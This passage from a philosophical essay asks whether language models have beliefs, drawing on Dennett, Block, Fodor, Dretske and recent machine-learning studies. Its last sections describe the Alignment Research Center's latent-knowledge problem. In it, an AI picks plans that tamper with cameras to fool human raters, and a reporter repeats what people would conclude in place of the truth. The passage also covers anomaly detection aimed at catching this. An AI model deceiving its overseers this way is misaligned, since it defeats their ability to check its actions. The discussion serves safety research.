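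Here a compression requirement can distinguish memorizing from adding without any inspection of the mechanism. Suppose the training data contains 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the memorizing network's answers to the other 8,938 are wrong in ways that follow no pattern. Listing those answers at seven bits each takes more than 60,000 bits. After grokking, "it adds modulo 113" predicts every answer in a few hundred bits. The requirement failed to exclude the complete table only because the table had the same input-output function as the box that adds. A network that has memorized its training data has a different function, and testing it on pairs outside that data will show the difference.

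### Many narrow rules

A network can also generalize without finding a single method. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how several large language models did arithmetic. They identified the parts of each model that mattered most for its answers. They found that individual neurons, the small computing units of a network, implemented simple rules, such as becoming active when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. Together, many such neurons explained most of the models' accuracy. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with both memorization and a robust general algorithm.

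Suppose a model has to add 226 and 68. Some neurons might favour answers between 280 and 300, while others favour answers ending in 4. Both groups would favour 294. No single neuron contains the answer or carries out the addition, and each would also help with thousands of other sums.

This model isn't a lookup table, because its rules cover problems that weren't in its training data. It is also less unified than the network that turns dials, since an engineer could damage its ability to work out the final digit without affecting its ability to work out the approximate size. Models have become far better at mathematics since 2024, but their better answers don't show whether later training replaced the narrow rules with a general method or only added more and better narrow rules.

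### Orbits without gravity

A model can reach the right answer to an arithmetic problem in several ways. When a model predicts events in the world, the corresponding question is whether it has a *world model*, an internal account of how things are arranged and what makes them change. Millière and Buckner thought in 2024 that the clearest evidence for world models came from small networks trained on board game moves, which learned to represent features of the board.

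*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this more severely. The researchers trained a network on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict orbits accurately, even in systems it had not seen. Johannes Kepler could also do this, using geometric rules, before Isaac Newton explained the orbits by gravity. To find out whether the network had learned something like Newton's laws, the researchers trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A network that already used those laws should have learned this quickly, but this network's predictions were poor, and the law of gravity they implied was nonsense. The implied law also changed depending on which part of the data the network was working on.

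Their general method has four steps:

1. Choose a world model, such as the position of the pieces in Othello, a game played with discs on a board.
2. Assign each possible position a label of 0 or 1 at random.
3. Train the network on a few sequences of moves and the labels of the positions they lead to.
4. Repeat this many times with new labels, and see how the network extends them to other sequences.

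If the network keeps track of the board, it should give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same position, and often different labels to sequences that lead to different positions. The networks did this only weakly. In Othello they tended to group positions that allow the same next moves, even when the boards were different. This grouping suits the networks' only task, which was to predict a legal move, but it doesn't fully track where the discs are.

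Later evidence supports the same conclusion for some other systems. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes a test of 14 leading video generators, all of which often broke the constraints of the scenes they showed. It also cites a 2025 study which found that such generators imitate similar cases from their training data rather than learn general physical principles.

Someone who believes that gravity weakens with distance can use that belief both to predict an orbit and to calculate a force. The orbit network resembles the man's twin whose table entry for buying bread is unconnected to the entry for advising a neighbour. Attributing a belief in Newton's laws to the network would predict its answers about orbits well and its answers about forces badly. The simpler description, that it continues orbits along their usual curves, predicts its answers better.

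The result concerns a specialized network that was not trained on physics textbooks, so it provides little evidence about what a general language model believes about gravity. It does show that excellent prediction in one task is weak evidence of a belief that should help with others. Vafa and colleagues discovered this by giving the network a new task and examining only its answers.

### Two things that a language model can compress

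One argument that every good language model has beliefs rests on a confusion between two sets of data. Its premises are that compression is the mark of belief and that a language model is a compressed version of its training data. People sometimes say the second because predicting text and compressing it are so closely connected.

Training makes the *model* better at predicting text that people wrote. A compression requirement on belief tests whether an *observer* can predict what the model writes by attributing beliefs to it. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. An ordinary file compression program shortens a novel considerably, but supposing that it has beliefs about the plot wouldn't help anyone predict its output. A chess program compresses no text, yet an observer can predict its moves very efficiently by attributing beliefs to it.

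One reason to expect some connection comes from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, whose argument Millière and Buckner report. He points out that a text is evidence about whatever produced it. The series 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 is easier to store as "the prime numbers below 20, in order" (although it omits 19) than as separate items. Similarly, the most efficient way to predict what someone will write next may be to represent what that person knows, believes and wants to say.

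If Andreas is right, good compression of text produces a model that represents the beliefs of the people who wrote the text. Millière and Buckner give the example of a model that writes accurately about birds when asked to answer as a scientist, and claims that birds are robots when asked to answer as a conspiracy theorist. An observer could predict both answers by attributing beliefs to the character the model is playing. An observer who attributed a single set of beliefs to the model itself would get one answer wrong, unless they added that it was playing a part. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the best current models are more consistent than this when the same decision is worded differently, although the prompts did not ask the models to change character.

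The test is also too easy to pass if the comparison is with a complete record. A trillion 16-bit parameters describe everything a model would do, and they are shorter than a list of its responses to 10^94 sequences by a factor of about 10^82. But shallow models are also far shorter than a list of their responses, and so is even the five-gigabyte table of word pairs. This is another reason to compare the attribution of beliefs with other short descriptions, as Bennett did.

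### A proof that was not in the training data

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Understanding AI* reported that month, in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", that he had found it with Claude, the company's language model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis".

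No model could have retrieved this proof from its training data, because nobody had written one before. A model also couldn't have produced it from the last few words alone, because a line in a long proof may depend on a definition thousands of lines earlier, and Lean rejects the proof if the two don't fit. The result is therefore much stronger evidence against the null hypothesis than anything Millière and Buckner had in 2024, when they noted that models often struggled with tasks unlike those in their training data.

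Memory may still have played a large part in the proof. Claude presumably learned a great deal of mathematics from its training data, and a proof can combine familiar lemmas and techniques in a new way, as human proofs do. Alpöge also guided the approach, although Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (2026) as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". An automatic checker can also help by letting a model discard its mistakes and try again, but a checker alone couldn't account for the success, since random attempts would never produce a proof of that length.

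The proof also doesn't show how Claude produced it, because it records the steps of the argument and not the computation behind them. Claude may have general methods of reasoning, or it may have an immense number of narrow rules that together produce the same results. Block would also point out that a correct proof could be an entry in his lookup table. That possibility matters to a definition of belief, but the counting argument rules it out as an explanation of how Claude works.

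### Which models the requirement excludes

Suppose three systems add pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999. There are a million questions, and each answer takes 11 bits, so recording all of a system's answers takes 11 million bits. An observer tries to shorten this record by assuming that each system believes the correct sum and listing only its mistakes. The first system has memorized one per cent of the sums and answers the others without any pattern. The second uses many narrow rules and gets 95 per cent right. The third has a general procedure.

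| System | Correct answers | Bits for "it believes the correct sum", plus a list of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized sums | 1% | About 11 million |
| Many narrow rules | 95% | About 840,000 |
| General procedure | 100% | A few hundred |

The requirement clearly excludes the memorizing system, because attributing beliefs to it saves almost nothing. For the same reason, it would exclude a language model that could recite a book but not answer questions about what happens in it. An observer could predict such a model perfectly by assuming that it will continue the text of *1984*, and attributing beliefs about Winston Smith to it would add nothing. A model that looks only at the last two tokens also fails, since an observer can predict its replies from its counts, and attributing beliefs to it would soon lead to wrong predictions.

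The system with many rules is harder to classify. Describing it by its beliefs takes less than a tenth of the bits in the record, so it passes a requirement that compares the description only with the record. But if it has a thousand rules of 40 bits each, a 40,000-bit list of them also predicts its mistakes. Under Bennett's unity condition, that shorter description would count against the system. An observer who can tolerate being wrong one time in twenty would still prefer the few hundred bits that describe its beliefs, just as Jones did well by using a simple pattern and accepting frequent errors.

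As the rules improve, the system moves gradually towards the third row. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, the list of mistakes shrinks to about 22,000 bits, and the belief description becomes shorter than the thousand rules. This can happen without a change in the kind of mechanism. The compression requirement therefore gives no fixed point at which a shallow model becomes a believer, and the answer for one model can differ from subject to subject. For example, a model might have beliefs about small sums but only habits with long ones.

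Memorized text and short-range statistics fall far short of predicting most of what the best current models do. We do not know whether a much larger collection of narrow rules would predict their behavior better than attributing beliefs to them does, because nobody has written out such a collection for a model of that size.

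## Whether belief requires internal structure

Suppose researchers wrote out every narrow rule that a large language model follows, and found that attributing beliefs to the model still predicted its answers better than the rules did. Dennett would consider that enough to show that the model has beliefs. Block would first want to know whether the model produces its answers in a way that rules out thought. Fodor would look for stored, structured states that cause the answers. The philosopher David Chalmers has recently suggested postponing the question by introducing a new word for whatever an observer can establish from behaviour alone.

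### Prediction first, representation afterwards

Dennett set no separate condition on a believer's internal states, since he looked for representations only after the intentional stance had worked. This leaves open why the stance works. Dennett answered that it works for a thermostat because somebody designed the device to be easy to understand in this way, and an engineer can also explain how the machinery does it. It works for people because evolution has shaped them to believe and want roughly what they ought to. He called this second answer true but uninformative, because it doesn't explain how the brain manages this.

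One popular explanation was that the brain has a *language of thought*. For each belief that an observer can attribute, there would be an internal state with parts that correspond to the words of a sentence such as "there is milk in the fridge". Reasoning would be a physical process that depends on how the parts are arranged. Dennett expected some version of this idea to prove correct, if its supporters interpreted it loosely enough. But he thought that many of them had confused two claims:

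- People's behaviour contains a real pattern, which an observer can describe by attributing beliefs.
- A roughly matching pattern in the brain produces the pattern in behaviour.

Dennett considered the pattern in behaviour to be beyond serious doubt. His main reason for also expecting a matching pattern in the brain was combinatorial explosion. If engineers want a system to recognize ten per cent more words, its internal complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude. The brain is finite and fast, yet it keeps learning new words and new behaviour. It must therefore have some economical way of generating representations, and human language is the only known model of one. He summed up the argument as "what else could it be?" He thought this justified investigating the hypothesis but not being sure of it, particularly since every version so far had run into a combinatorial explosion of its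 own.

If the hypothesis is true, Dennett's believers have internal structure, but the structure isn't what makes them believers. Similarly, a car needs a powerful engine to reach 200 kilometres an hour, but "fast" describes how the car moves, not its engine.

In "Real Patterns", Dennett explained how behaviour could be orderly without a matching process behind it. He quoted the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who said that Aristotle's account of practical reasoning would generally be absurd as a description of actual mental processes. A woman who takes an umbrella because it looks like rain need not have gone through the premises that rain makes people wet and that umbrellas prevent this. Anscombe thought the account was interesting because it describes an order that is there whenever people act on intentions. Dennett added that natural selection can produce such an order. A bird's wing,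 for example, follows aerodynamic principles that are not written anywhere in the bird.

Words may also make beliefs look more definite than the states behind them. In one of Dennett's examples, a customer asks for some baked beans and the waiter asks, "How many?" People constantly have to put their opinions into exact sentences, which makes it easy to suppose that the sentences were in their heads all along.

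Dennett accepted that on this view beliefs don't depend on a system's program. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011) describes Dennett's example of two robots that behave like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes resemble Mary's as closely as one likes. Sally uses a different computational strategy, so her delays and errors may not match Mary's. Dennett attributes all of Mary's beliefs to both robots because these attributions predict their everyday actions equally well.

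Stich thinks that Dennett himself found it hard to stick to a purely predictive criterion. Dennett once allowed that if some "people" turned out to be organic puppets under the remote control of Martians, this would upset everyone's assumptions about who is a believer. But the puppets would be as predictable as ever, so by that criterion the discovery should make no difference. Stich concludes that the concept of belief that matters morally isn't purely predictive. The example is weaker evidence that belief requires a particular internal structure, because people seem to be disturbed by somebody else being in control. Byrne made much the same point about Peacocke's marionette.

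### Ruling out one kind of processing

Block's psychologism, when extended from intelligence to belief, implies that machines that look up stored replies don't have beliefs, but it doesn't describe how something must work internally to have them.

Block's rule is little help with language models, because they have too many possible inputs for any of them to be a complete lookup table.

### Beliefs as stored sentences

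Fodor proposed a positive requirement. Ludwig, in *Dispositionalism, Yay!*, a set of lecture slides, summarizes his view in three claims:

- Thinking takes place in an internal system of representations whose parts combine much as words do in sentences.
- To believe or want something is to stand in a computational relation to one of these mental sentences.
- Each belief is a separate item in a "belief box" and helps to cause what the person thinks and does.

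The box is a metaphor for how the mind uses a sentence. If one person believes that there is milk in the fridge and another only hopes so, then on Fodor's view both have the same mental sentence, but their minds use it differently. The believer relies on it when making plans, for example by going to the fridge instead of the shop. Because the parts of these sentences can be reused, anyone who can think that the dog is chasing the cat can also think that the cat is chasing the dog.

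Dennett called Fodor's view "industrial-strength Realism". As Dennett describes it, Fodor thinks the brain contains a perfectly orderly process, which slips and distractions partly hide. Suppose a man who has seen the milk in the fridge absent-mindedly buys more. Fodor can say there is a definite fact about whether the man still believed he had milk and failed to use that belief. Dennett thinks there is sometimes no such fact. In another version of his story about Jones and Brown, they interpret a woman called Ella differently, yet both predict her behaviour well. They may even disagree about whether she will kill herself, and Dennett holds that whatever she does, there may be no deeper fact about which of them was right about her beliefs.

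### Sorting cards and telling lies

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, defend a version of Fodor's view with evidence from psychology. Their main opponent is Eric Schwitzgebel, who holds that to believe something is to have a suitable set of dispositions. For example, someone who believes that there is bourbon in the cabinet will go there to make a Manhattan, and will be disappointed to find rye. Schwitzgebel's theory includes feelings, which Dennett's test does not mention, but neither requires stored representations.

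One piece of evidence for internal structure comes from a card-sorting task. Psychologists asked some people to make a pile of spades and clubs, and others to make a pile of cards that were not diamonds and not hearts. The two piles should be identical, but the people given the negative instruction were slower and made more mistakes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain this by the structure of what each group believed about the task. Someone who believes the task is to collect spades and clubs can match a spade directly to that belief. Someone with the negative belief must first work out that a spade is neither a diamond nor a heart. Schwitzgebel could add slowness to the dispositions that go with the negative belief, but this wouldn't explain why people who have it are slower.

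The experiment is good evidence that people's beliefs about such tasks have parts, including one that works like the word "not". It doesn't follow that having parts is what makes them beliefs. Dennett could accept the explanation as a discovery about how human believers work.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's argument about causes is a more direct challenge, because it concerns what a belief has to be. They argue that a disposition can't produce an action without a mental event, such as the activation of a representation, just as a fragile glass doesn't break unless something hits it. One could reply that whatever underlies the disposition does the causing. But no single kind of brain state seems to underlie the same belief in everyone, and anyone who says that mental representations underlie it has conceded the point. Beliefs must also cause other beliefs, as when someone who believes that *P*,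 and that if *P* then *Q*, comes to believe that *Q*.

Dennett answered a similar objection in a footnote to "Real Patterns". If a restaurant puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window, the sign will draw more people in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer passers-by will understand it, and changing its meaning will affect the crowd more than changing its colour. He thinks this is enough to show that beliefs have causal powers, since scientists ordinarily look for causes by varying one thing and observing its effect on another. The reply shows that beliefs make a difference to what people do, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also want to know the mechanism, which can't be inferred from the size of the crowd.

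Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also need to say what makes a stored representation a belief and not, for example, a hope. They answer that beliefs obey certain laws, which psychologists can discover, about how people acquire, store and change them. In a 1959 experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith, people turned knobs for a while, then agreed to tell others that this had been fun. Those paid $1 to lie later said they had liked the task more than those paid $20 did. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but $1 was not, so the people who got $1 unconsciously came to believe that the task was fun to avoid thinking badly of themselves.

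Schwitzgebel asks which beliefs a person is supposed to have stored. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and fewer than 127, but it seems unlikely that anyone stores a sentence for each number. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that this is a question for experiments, because people can usually retrieve a stored belief faster than they can infer a new one. On their view, a person who has to work out that there are fewer than 127 planets did not literally believe it before. They admit that any scientifically respectable theory of this kind "makes a hash of our intuitions" about who believes what.

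Storing beliefs separately helps to explain how people hold contradictory ones. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. If he stored these beliefs separately and used them on different occasions, the contradiction could have lasted.

Schwitzgebel, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, replies that the stored-state view mistakes "a cartoon sketch of the mind" for the real thing. He asks, among other things, which specific representations are supposed to do the causing. An example from Dennett, which Stich quotes, shows why this may be hard to answer. Jacques shoots Pierre in Trafalgar Square, Sherlock arrests him, Tom reads about it in the *Times* and Boris reads about it in *Pravda*. All four believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square, but they learned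 this in such different ways that they can hardly share one internal state. Stich, who thinks beliefs are internal states that cause behaviour, answers that the four states need only be similar enough for the purposes of the conversation.

### Why the bent strip isn't a belief

One could require only that a believer have an internal state that carries information and controls behaviour, rather than mental sentences. A thermostat's metal strip meets that condition, but the philosopher Fred Dretske, in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, thought this was not enough for belief. The strip controls the heat only because an engineer who knew that it bends with the temperature connected it to the switch. That the strip indicates the temperature therefore explains the wiring only through what the engineer knew.

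Dretske held that an internal state becomes a belief when learning gives it control over behaviour because of what it indicates. Suppose a rat repeatedly finds food after hearing a tone. A brain state that occurs when the tone sounds starts to send the rat to the food tray. The state gains this control because it indicates the tone, whether or not anyone else knows that it does. If the state had occurred at random, the rat would not have learned to act on it.

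Dretske's account explains why tracking the temperature isn't enough for belief, but it does so by requiring a history of learning rather than more internal structure. A device that learned by trial and error when to turn on the heat might have beliefs. On this account, an exact but accidental copy of the trained rat would lack the rat's beliefs until it had learned something for itself. Block, by contrast, thought an accidental copy of his machine would be no different from the original.

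Language models do better than thermostats by Dretske's standard, because no engineer decides what each internal state will do. Training gives these states control over the output when they help predict text. It is less clear whether they gain this control because of what they indicate about the world or only because of what they indicate about the next word.

### Quasi-belief

People who study language models may want to discuss what a model believes without first settling whether belief requires internal structure. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the models as having *quasi-beliefs*. Congdon quotes his definition: a system has a quasi-belief that *p* if one can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes *p*, using an appropriate interpretation scheme. Interpretationists use this condition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses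 it only to define a new term and leaves open whether a system with quasi-beliefs really believes anything.

An engineer can then ask whether a model quasi-believes it is writing a program for Windows or for Linux. The engineer can answer this without refuting Block, and the answer will help predict which commands the model uses.

Chalmers says that quasi-beliefs are easy to have and need not involve mental states at all. His example is a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map of an apartment. One can interpret it as believing that the apartment occupies a certain space and wanting to cover that space. A thermostat would seem to qualify in the same way, unless an "appropriate" interpretation scheme has to meet something like Bennett's unity condition. A lookup table that always replies as one particular person would also qualify. Chalmers can accept both results, because calling something a quasi-believer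 doesn't imply that it thinks.

Congdon doubts the term "quasi-belief" is much use for language models, since telling a model to act as a villain can instantly reverse its quasi-beliefs. Chalmers thinks a core of consistent behaviour is enough to give a model many quasi-beliefs, even if its behaviour on some subjects is too inconsistent for it to have any. Smolin and Wilder's experiments suggest that the best models have such a core, at least when they judge probabilities and make decisions based on them.

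Congdon also thinks that people will eventually have to determine whether a language model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. That depends on what they want to know. Predicting a model's next command doesn't require an answer, but deciding whether a model deserves blame for lying might.

Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, distinguishes the beliefs that people attribute to each other in everyday life from the internal states that some cognitive scientists call beliefs, and argues that either can occur without the other. He suggests that interpretationism is an attractive account of the everyday kind. If Curry is right, Dennett and Fodor may disagree partly because they use the word "belief" for different things.

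### The interpretationist case for language models

Anyone who accepts interpretationism as a theory of belief can argue that language models really have beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop such an argument in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* Their opponents think a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written and has no beliefs of its own.

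The opponents can explain how models write meaningful new sentences. The word "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page refers to the poet because the author of the original page was referring to him. Similarly, a program could take a sentence about Shakespeare's birth and replace his name with another chosen at random. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false and perhaps new, but it is meaningful because its words and grammar come from people.

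Names that a model invents are harder to explain in this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for them and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid and died during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although presumably nobody had used it for him before.

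A simple explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. An observer who assumes this can also predict the model's answers to further questions, such as where Starlight was born. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the name could instead get its meaning from the intentions of the people who gave feedback during training, the model's creators, the user who wrote the prompt or the reader. They find difficulties with all four. For example, if a random process produced the same prompt, the answer would still seem to refer to Robespierre, although no user had intended anything. They think the reader's intentions are the most promising alternative. But a reader could also understand a sentence formed by chance when wind blew over sand, and Lederman and Mahowald don't think such a sentence would mean anything.

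Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if they explain its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald take this to mean, roughly, that the explanation is simple enough compared with the alternatives and predicts accurately enough across a wide enough range of possible circumstances. By this standard, a falling apple has no desire to reach the ground, and neither does the falling stone that Orseau and colleagues classed as a device. A desire for coffee does explain why someone buys a cup, because an explanation in terms of the customer's cells would be much more complicated and not much more accurate.

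Their argument is also meant for people who are unsure about interpretationism. Suppose someone gives it a 40 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, the new names raise the probability that the model has beliefs from 50 to 90 per cent, and if it is false they make no difference. The overall probability then rises by 0.4 × 40 = 16 percentage points. These figures are invented, but anyone who gives interpretationism some chance of being true, and accepts that the names are evidence if it is, should become more confident that language models have beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald add that having beliefs doesn't imply great intelligence, since rabbits and spiders have them too.

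The argument won't persuade someone who rejects interpretationism because of Block's machine, since a lookup table could contain the same replies about Marion Starlight.

Goldstein and Levinstein relied less on behaviour in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). They mostly discussed whether language models have mental representations, but also considered their dispositions to act. For action, the crucial question was whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They found that models' behaviour in games suggested the rich plans that belief and desire require, but the evidence was not decisive. Someone who requires both suitable representations and suitable behaviour may be able to exclude Block's machine, but can no longer say that successful interpretation is enough for belief.

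### Four test cases

The table below applies each answer to a thermostat, a lookup table that always replies as a particular person would, Block's Martian and a language model. Block's Martian behaves as people do, but its mind works differently. Some verdicts are inferred from a view rather than stated by the philosophers who hold it.

| What belief requires | Thermostat | Lookup table | Martian | Language model |
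|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only predictability | Yes, but barely | Yes | Yes | Yes, where attributing beliefs predicts best |
| No disqualifying processing | Not settled | No | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| Stored, structured states that cause behaviour | No | No | Only if it has such states | Depends on its internal states |
| Quasi-belief only | Quasi-belief | Quasi-belief | Quasi-belief | Quasi-belief |

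The lookup table is the main problem for Dennett's view, because he can deny that it has beliefs only by adding a requirement about internal structure, such as a limit on storage.

Block avoids this cost but leaves three of the four cases open. They include the thermostat, because a bending strip doesn't look anything up.

The lookup table doesn't meet Fodor's requirement, even though it contains far more stored sentences than any person could, because it only prints them as replies. It never uses "my nephew is a professor" as a premise to infer anything else. The thermostat fails because its states have no parts to recombine. No part of its cold-room state stands for the room, so it has no part it could reuse to represent that the room is empty.

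Martians are a harder case for Fodor. If they reason without anything like sentences, he has to say that they believe nothing, even though they trade with us and enjoy our films. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum may have to deny beliefs to even more Martians, if the laws that define belief are those of human psychology. A Martian who lied for a dollar by calling a boring task interesting, and still thought it was boring, would break one of these laws. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could let each species have its own laws, but they would then have to explain why the states that obey them are all beliefs.

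Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson require that earlier thoughts cause later ones in the right way, which avoids most of this problem. Their requirement excludes the lookup table without demanding anything like sentences, so the Martians could meet it. But it is much vaguer than Fodor's because it doesn't specify what the right way is.

These tests apply to people too. If neuroscientists discovered that the brain contains no stored sentences, Fodor would have to conclude that nobody believes anything. Stich accepts a similar risk for his own view, whereas Dennett wanted people's status as believers and moral agents to survive almost any discovery about the brain. We are much more certain that people have beliefs than we are of any theory of how the brain stores them, which is a good reason not to make one kind of storage part of the definition of belief.

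Chalmers avoids these problems by leaving open whether there is real belief in all four cases, so quasi-belief can't explain what a person has that a lookup table lacks.

For language models, the stored-state view requires the most investigation. Fodor's followers can't tell from a model's answers alone whether it believes that there is milk in the fridge. They would have to find out whether the model stores this as a structured state, whether it uses that state in different pieces of reasoning, and whether altering the state changes the answers that depend on it.

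## Knowledge a language model has but does not report

Some AI safety researchers want to look for internal states of this kind because a model may hold information that never appears in its answers. In a 2021 Alignment Research Center report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu call such information *latent knowledge*, and the problem of getting a model to report it "eliciting latent knowledge". The Center describes the goal as getting models to answer straightforward questions honestly when the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it.

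### The diamond in the vault

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery that no person could operate. The system chooses what to do as follows:

1. A trained model, the predictor, receives what the camera has recorded so far and a possible sequence of actions.
2. It predicts what the camera will show if the system takes those actions.
3. A second model, trained on people's judgments, rates how good the predicted video looks.
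4. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose video gets a high rating.

Some of these sequences keep thieves out, but others let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera, and the predicted video looks just as good. More cameras would make this harder, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu don't want to depend on staying ahead of a system searching for plans that would fool them.

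"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a model that predicts what a camera guarding a diamond will show if a given plan is carried out. It argues that the model "knows" when a plan tampers with the camera, since it could not otherwise predict what the camera will show once it stops showing the room. Suppose a thief makes the camera replay an old recording, and a guard then walks in. A model that has taken the replay into account will predict a video without the guard. If it gets hundreds of such cases right, an observer can predict its output by supposing that it believes the camera is showing a recording. So the predictive criterion also attributes this knowledge to the model, as long as the observer considers many possible plans and not just one video of the diamond.

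The obvious way to get at the knowledge is to add a part that answers questions, called the reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal calculations. People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so they would train the reporter on simple plans in which any tampering is obvious. Two very different reporters would get every training question right:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether that point is inside the vault.
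- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan, and gives that answer.

The translator and the simulator disagree only when the tampering would fool a person. The translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe. If the people supplying the training answers made any mistakes, training would favour the simulator, because the simulator would copy those mistakes.

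The Alignment Research Center offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposed solutions. Some proposals would have trained the reporter so that it would be bad at other tasks that involve predicting people. The Center's *ELK prize results* argues that a disguised human simulator could do badly on those tasks and still answer questions about the vault as a person would.

The two reporters have different input-output functions, so their answers distinguish them in principle. In practice this is hard to use, because the answers differ only where people don't know which one is right. A harder case for a criterion based on outputs is a second predictor that consists of an enormous lookup table, which stores the video that the first predictor would produce for every plan. The two predictors agree on every input, although only the first works out where the diamond is. Under a criterion that considers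 only their videos, either both predictors know about the theft or neither does. A direct translator, however, would have nothing to translate in the table, because the table's only internal state is the number of the entry it is reading.

### Knowledge as part of an explanation

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach, which asks why the predictor expects a diamond to appear on camera. It has three steps:

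1. Collect many cases in which the diamond stayed in the vault and nobody tampered with anything.
2. Find out what inside the model explains its predictions in those cases. They are very specific, since millions of pixels have to form a diamond, several cameras have to agree, and the diamond has to stay where it was.
3. In a new case where the model predicts a picture of a diamond, check whether the same explanation applies.

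For example, if the model simulates light and matter, the normal explanation for a picture of the diamond is that light keeps bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of the video, the picture stays the same, but this explanation no longer applies because the arrangement was not stable. Even an atom-for-atom replica would count as a different reason for the picture.

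The Alignment Research Center proposed this as a way to detect anomalies, not as a definition of knowledge. But it suggests that a model knows a fact if the best explanation of its predictions relies on that fact. In the replay example, we can't explain why the predictor leaves the guard out of the video without mentioning something in the model that represents the replay, so by this criterion the predictor knows about the replay regardless of what its reporter outputs.

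The criterion is only as clear as its notion of explanation, and the Alignment Research Center said it did not yet have an adequate one. It didn't expect to be able to prove that a complicated model's parameters lead to a given pattern of predictions, so it was looking for something weaker than proof.

It can also be hard to decide which fact an explanation picks out. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the collected cases, the normal explanation might include the absence of thieves. A clever new defence against a thief would then look as abnormal as tampering. The suggested remedy is to add a second instrument, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, and trace both readings to their nearest shared cause. After a successful defence, both readings are normal because the diamond is still there, but they don't share that cause if a thief has tampered with the camera and the plate.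 Using many such instruments might show that a state of the model stands for the diamond's safety rather than the absence of thieves.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested many detectors that use a model's internal features to flag unusual cases. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked on all of them.

### Which explanation of a table counts

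The table predictor shows a diamond for plan 4,071 because entry 4,071 contains a video of a diamond. A different entry explains its output for plan 4,072. A full explanation of what the table does while running would list its entries and the rule for finding them. Nothing on that list would represent the thief or the replay across different plans, so by the explanation-based criterion, the table doesn't know about either.

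However, we can also ask why the table's entries are accurate. Millions of correct videos can't be luck. They are correct because somebody copied them from a predictor that kept track of the diamond, and that explanation depends heavily on the diamond's position. If this explanation counts, the table knows where the diamond is after all. Similarly, many of a language model's answers are right because the people who wrote its training data knew the facts.

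The Alignment Research Center distinguishes two kinds of explanation for a model's predictions. A teleological explanation is that the model makes certain predictions because its developers trained it to match reality. A mechanistic explanation refers only to the model's parameters and inputs. The parameters "screen off" the training, so someone who has them learns nothing more about what the model will do from knowing how it was trained. The center therefore looks for mechanistic explanations.

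This is a good reason to ignore training when explaining what a model outputs, but not when explaining why the outputs are true. That requires saying how the parameters came to fit the world, even for a model that simulates the vault in detail. The simulation and the lookup table both have a history that explains their accuracy, so having one doesn't distinguish them. A criterion that accepted such histories would also be far too liberal. It would attribute knowledge of the moon's position to a printed tide table, which is accurate because the people who made it knew how the moon moves.

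In the proposal, "the best explanation" therefore has to mean the best explanation of how a system produces its outputs *now*, which may not be the shortest one. For example, "write down every sum" is a very short description of the complete table for addition modulo 113, but it explains how to fill in the table, not how a system uses the table to answer a question.

With these two restrictions, the criterion applies to a lookup table in the same way whether programmers wrote it or it arose by accident, as Block thought a theory should. Dretske would object, since he held that a state is a belief only if learning gave it its role. The criterion is also explicitly about mechanism, so it can't support the idea that outputs alone are enough for belief. It doesn't exclude the thermostat either, since the metal strip's state represents a cold room and fully explains why the boiler comes on.

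### A capital city learned by heart

Knowledge can consist of stored answers, even if we reject the lookup table. Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia memorized it, and there is no way to work it out. The same is true of telephone numbers and birthdays. So measuring how much text a language model has memorized doesn't show how little it knows.

Whether a stored item counts as knowledge depends on what other responses rely on it. A woman who knows that Canberra is the capital can say where the parliament meets, address a letter to an embassy, or correct someone who thinks the capital is Sydney. If she learned that the government had moved to Hobart, all of these responses would change, whereas Block's machine would need a separate correction for each.

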